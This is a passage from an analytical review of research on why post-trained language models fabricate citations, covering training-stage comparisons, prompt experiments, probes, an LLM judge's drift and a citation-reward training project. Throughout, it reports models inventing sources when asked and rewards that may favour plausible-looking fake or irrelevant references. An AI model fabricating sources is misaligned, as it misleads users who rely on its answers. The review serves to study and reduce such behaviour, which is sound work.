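| Tülu 3 8B | 21.3% → 80.3% | 9.4% → 52.8% | 44% → 66% |

For two of the three models, nearly all the increase in answers with fake citations came from citing more often. When these models did cite, their answers were about as likely to contain a fake citation before post-training as after. Only the 8B model's citing answers became clearly more likely to contain one, and they also had more citations each (about 1.8, up from 1.2), so there were more chances for one to be fake.

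Most of the rise also came before the model received any reward. SFT added 20 to 31 percentage points to the fabrication rate, DPO added 12 to 16, and the final stage changed it by less than 2. Rewards could still have affected SFT indirectly, because some of Tülu's example conversations came from GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences. But the DPO stage is the most direct place to look for an effect of preferences, and the share of answers with citations rose by 17 to 21 points during that stage. Lambert and colleagues published their preference pairs, so a researcher could check whether the preferred answers contained more citations than the rejected ones.

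The test did not find the predicted larger increase in fabrication on obscure questions. Each stage multiplied the odds of fabrication by about 2.4, and by a further 1.09 for obscure questions (95% interval 0.98 to 1.21). This null result was initially weak evidence against the prediction because Naboulsi had tested only 12 of the 23 planned checkpoints, which cut the chance of detecting an effect of the expected size from 97.5% to 73%.

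After seeing the result, Naboulsi added three of the planned checkpoints, under a rule that did not depend on their results. With 15 checkpoints, the chance of detection was 83% and the factor was 0.93 (0.86 to 1.01), which is reasonable evidence against a selective rise. The overall increase on obscure questions was smaller but still large, from 8.1% to 44.8%.

### Asking for citations

The prompt experiment provides stronger evidence about cause, because it changes the instruction and leaves the model alone. One prompt was the question by itself, and another also asked for at least two academic citations. For post-trained models, the request raised the estimated fabrication rate from 34.2% to 73.7%. For base models, the rate fell from 9.0% to 0.8%, mostly because they stopped citing. The difference between the two changes is

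39.5 − (−8.3) = 47.8 percentage points

With 15 checkpoints it was 41.5 points. The increase for post-trained models hardly changed, but one of the new checkpoints, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, fabricated more when asked for citations (71.7%, up from 47.8%). Naboulsi could not explain why this base model behaved like a post-trained one.

Asking for citations might also make answers longer, which leaves more room for fake sources. A third prompt tested this by asking for at least three substantial paragraphs without mentioning sources. Post-trained models fabricated sources in 45.5% of those answers, 28.4 percentage points less than when asked for citations.

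The 28.4-point difference depends on how Naboulsi checked the citations. The registered procedure counted any citation that matched a database record as real without further review, and it gave a difference of 12.6 points. But when Naboulsi checked 20 of these matches by hand, eight were fabricated. An LLM judge with web search then rechecked 6,852 of the matches, which raised the difference to 28.4 points. The registered procedure missed fabrications most often in answers to the request for citations, so 12.6 is probably too low. The judge marked some real citations as fabricated, and it rechecked the most citations in answers to that request, so 28.4 may be too high.

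Part of each figure follows from the scoring rule, which counts an answer as fabricated if any of its citations is fake. If each citation independently had a 50% chance of being fake, an answer with one citation would count as fabricated 50% of the time, and an answer with two would count 75% of the time. Asking for two citations would therefore raise the rate even if each citation were no more likely to be fake. When Naboulsi adjusted for the number of citations in the 15-checkpoint analysis, the odds ratio for the difference between base and post-trained models fell from 6.75 to 2.28. But the request itself changes the number of citations, so the adjusted figure cannot cleanly separate the effect of giving more citations from the effect of each citation being more likely to be fake.

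### Plain instruction-following

Naboulsi's verdict of "possibly, but not proven" leaves open the simpler explanation that post-trained models do what users ask. A model told to provide two citations, with no way to look them up, will invent some. The length control rules out a general demand for longer answers as the cause, but it doesn't rule out instruction-following.

The fourth prompt, which told models to say plainly if they weren't certain that a source existed, fits the same explanation. Across all 12 checkpoints, it reduced fabrication from 29.4% to 8.2% on obscure questions and from 55.0% to 13.9% on unanswerable ones. Much of the behaviour therefore depends on what the user asks for. The Qwen result suggests that a model may not need preference training to invent sources on request.

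Instruction-following explains the differences between training stages less well. On IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions such as word limits, Lambert and colleagues' 8B model scored 72.8 after SFT and 81.1 after DPO, while its fabrication rate rose from 35.6% to 51.1%. The 70B model's IFEval score hardly changed, from 82.1 to 82.6, yet its fabrication rate rose from 28.5% to 40.7%. DPO probably changed something other than this kind of compliance, such as the models' preference for fuller answers.

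The two explanations can both be true. If GPT-4o gave high ratings to answers that complied with a request for sources, without checking that the sources existed, training on those ratings would reward both compliance and fabrication.

### A preference model that sees only the surface

Naboulsi next tested whether an evaluator that never checks sources would favour the post-trained models. The evaluator was a simple preference model that used four features of each answer: the number of citations, how well they followed a standard format, and the plausibility of the author names and of the journal names. After training on Tülu answers, it ranked the final OLMo model's answer above the base model's in 86% of 3,600 pairs.

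This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the preference model seems to have learned to tell base-model answers from post-trained ones, not to predict anyone's preferences. Its training set contained 7,200 answers from each group. The result shows that post-trained answers have recognisable citation patterns, but not whether real reward models score those patterns higher. One such model, Skywork, penalised extra citations in Hou and colleagues' analysis.

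When both answers had the same number of citations, the preference for the post-trained answer fell to 51.55%. Naboulsi concludes that the preference model rewards having more citations and that plausible-looking details add almost nothing. But 856 of those 904 pairs were ties, probably because neither answer cited anything, and each tie counts as half a win. In the other 48 pairs, the preference model chose the post-trained answer 38 times, or 79%. The details may still matter, but 48 pairs are too few to tell.

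### Signs of fabrication inside a model

In the remaining experiment, Naboulsi trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on the 8B Tülu model. A probe that scores 0.5 separates fabricated citations from real ones no better than chance, and one that scores 1 separates them perfectly. A probe trained to separate true statements from false ones scored 0.434 on citations, which was indistinguishable from chance. One trained on citations scored 0.886 on new questions, and question difficulty did not explain its success.

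The model therefore processes real and invented citations differently, but the difference could reflect how familiar a title is rather than whether the citation is real. The registered test was for the 70B model, which Naboulsi could not afford to run.

### A judge that changed and a single annotator

The fabrication rates depend on the LLM judge, whose behaviour changed during the study. For the first 16,500 citations, it skipped its checks on 1.6% and called 36.9% fabricated. Over the next 7,500, it skipped its checks on 12.9% and called 49.1% fabricated. It then went back to checking almost everything, but still called 49.8% fabricated. The mix of citations had hardly changed, so the judge had probably become stricter.

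A stricter judge would distort the comparisons only if it affected some prompts or training stages more than others. Naboulsi found no clear sign of this across the three periods, either by prompt (p = 0.12) or by stage (p = 0.83). The effect did differ between prompts in a test based on how much checking the judge did, but this was almost entirely due to the prompt that allowed uncertainty. Naboulsi also had the judge reassess 500 citations from the first two periods. About 17% of verdicts changed from each period, with no detectable difference between prompts, although the sample was small.

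Naboulsi alone labelled the citations used to test the judge. In a sample of 150, 48 of the judge's 60 "fabricated" verdicts in one category matched the human label. When the sample is weighted to represent all the citations, the whole checking procedure was right 71.9% of the time, while calling every citation real would have been right 54.6% of the time. A second annotator would show how much these figures depend on one person's judgement, especially for legal citations, where the judge had no access to the main case-law database. The 56.7% is therefore a rough estimate. The large differences between prompts are more reliable, because errors that affect every prompt equally tend to shrink those differences.

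### Real citations that do not support the claim

Naboulsi had registered "misgrounded" as a separate outcome for real citations that don't support the claim, and recorded none. The zero is a result of the method, because "misgrounded" was not among the verdicts the judge could give. The judge was instructed to use the surrounding text only to identify the cited work, not to grade whether the work supported the claim.

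The judge called a citation fabricated if its identifier led to a real paper other than the one described, so the fabricated category includes some citations that an existence check might accept. Naboulsi does not report how many.

The study therefore cannot show whether post-training changed the share of real citations that support their claims. A researcher could find out by running a support check on the published answers. The base models produced only 2,130 citations in total, too few for a precise comparison, while the SFT checkpoints produced 9,188 and the DPO checkpoints 14,731.

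### The missing training experiment

Naboulsi calls for an experiment that changes the reward. A researcher could start four runs from the same SFT checkpoint, with the same questions and the same reward for following instructions. The first run would not score citations, the second would reward any citation, the third would reward only sources that exist, and the fourth would reward only sources that support the claim. If the first run fabricated as much as the second, instruction-following would explain the fabrication better than the citation reward would. Comparing the third and fourth would show whether rewarding existence leads to more citations that don't support the claim.

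Sahoo and Shenk's legal model cited more when its reward counted citations, but the same reward also paid for length and jargon. A Stanford course project by Goyal, *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, comes closer, because it tests an existence reward. Goyal used GRPO to train Llama 3.1 8B to cite medical papers from memory. A program looked up each reference in two scholarly indexes, and the reward was

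(real references − 2 × fabricated references) / (all references) − 0.1 × (share of sentences without a citation)

An answer with no references got a reward of −1. On 40 new questions, with four answers to each, the fabricated share of references fell from 85.5% to 76.7% after training, and the number of real ones rose from 168 to 287. The reward clearly reduced fabrication, but memory seems to matter at least as much, since a 70B model without this training fabricated only 68.5% of its references.

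The trained model also kept giving nearly eight references per answer and averaged −1.31, although citing nothing would have been easier and scored higher, at −1.

The trained model cited famous sources more often, as one would expect if they are easier to recall correctly. Mentions of the *New England Journal of Medicine* rose from 68 to 89. Asked how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, the original model cited a study on that subject, while the trained model cited better-known papers about cannabidiol for anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia.

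Goyal attributes this to a reward for existence but not relevance. But the reward fell most on this question, so citing famous papers did not raise it here. The model may have learned the habit on questions where it did raise the reward, then applied it too widely. This is also a single example from one training run, and Goyal's audit for reward hacking looked for repeated references and sparse citing, not irrelevant sources. Checking how many of the 168 real references from before training and the 287 from after it supported their claims would show whether that share had changed.
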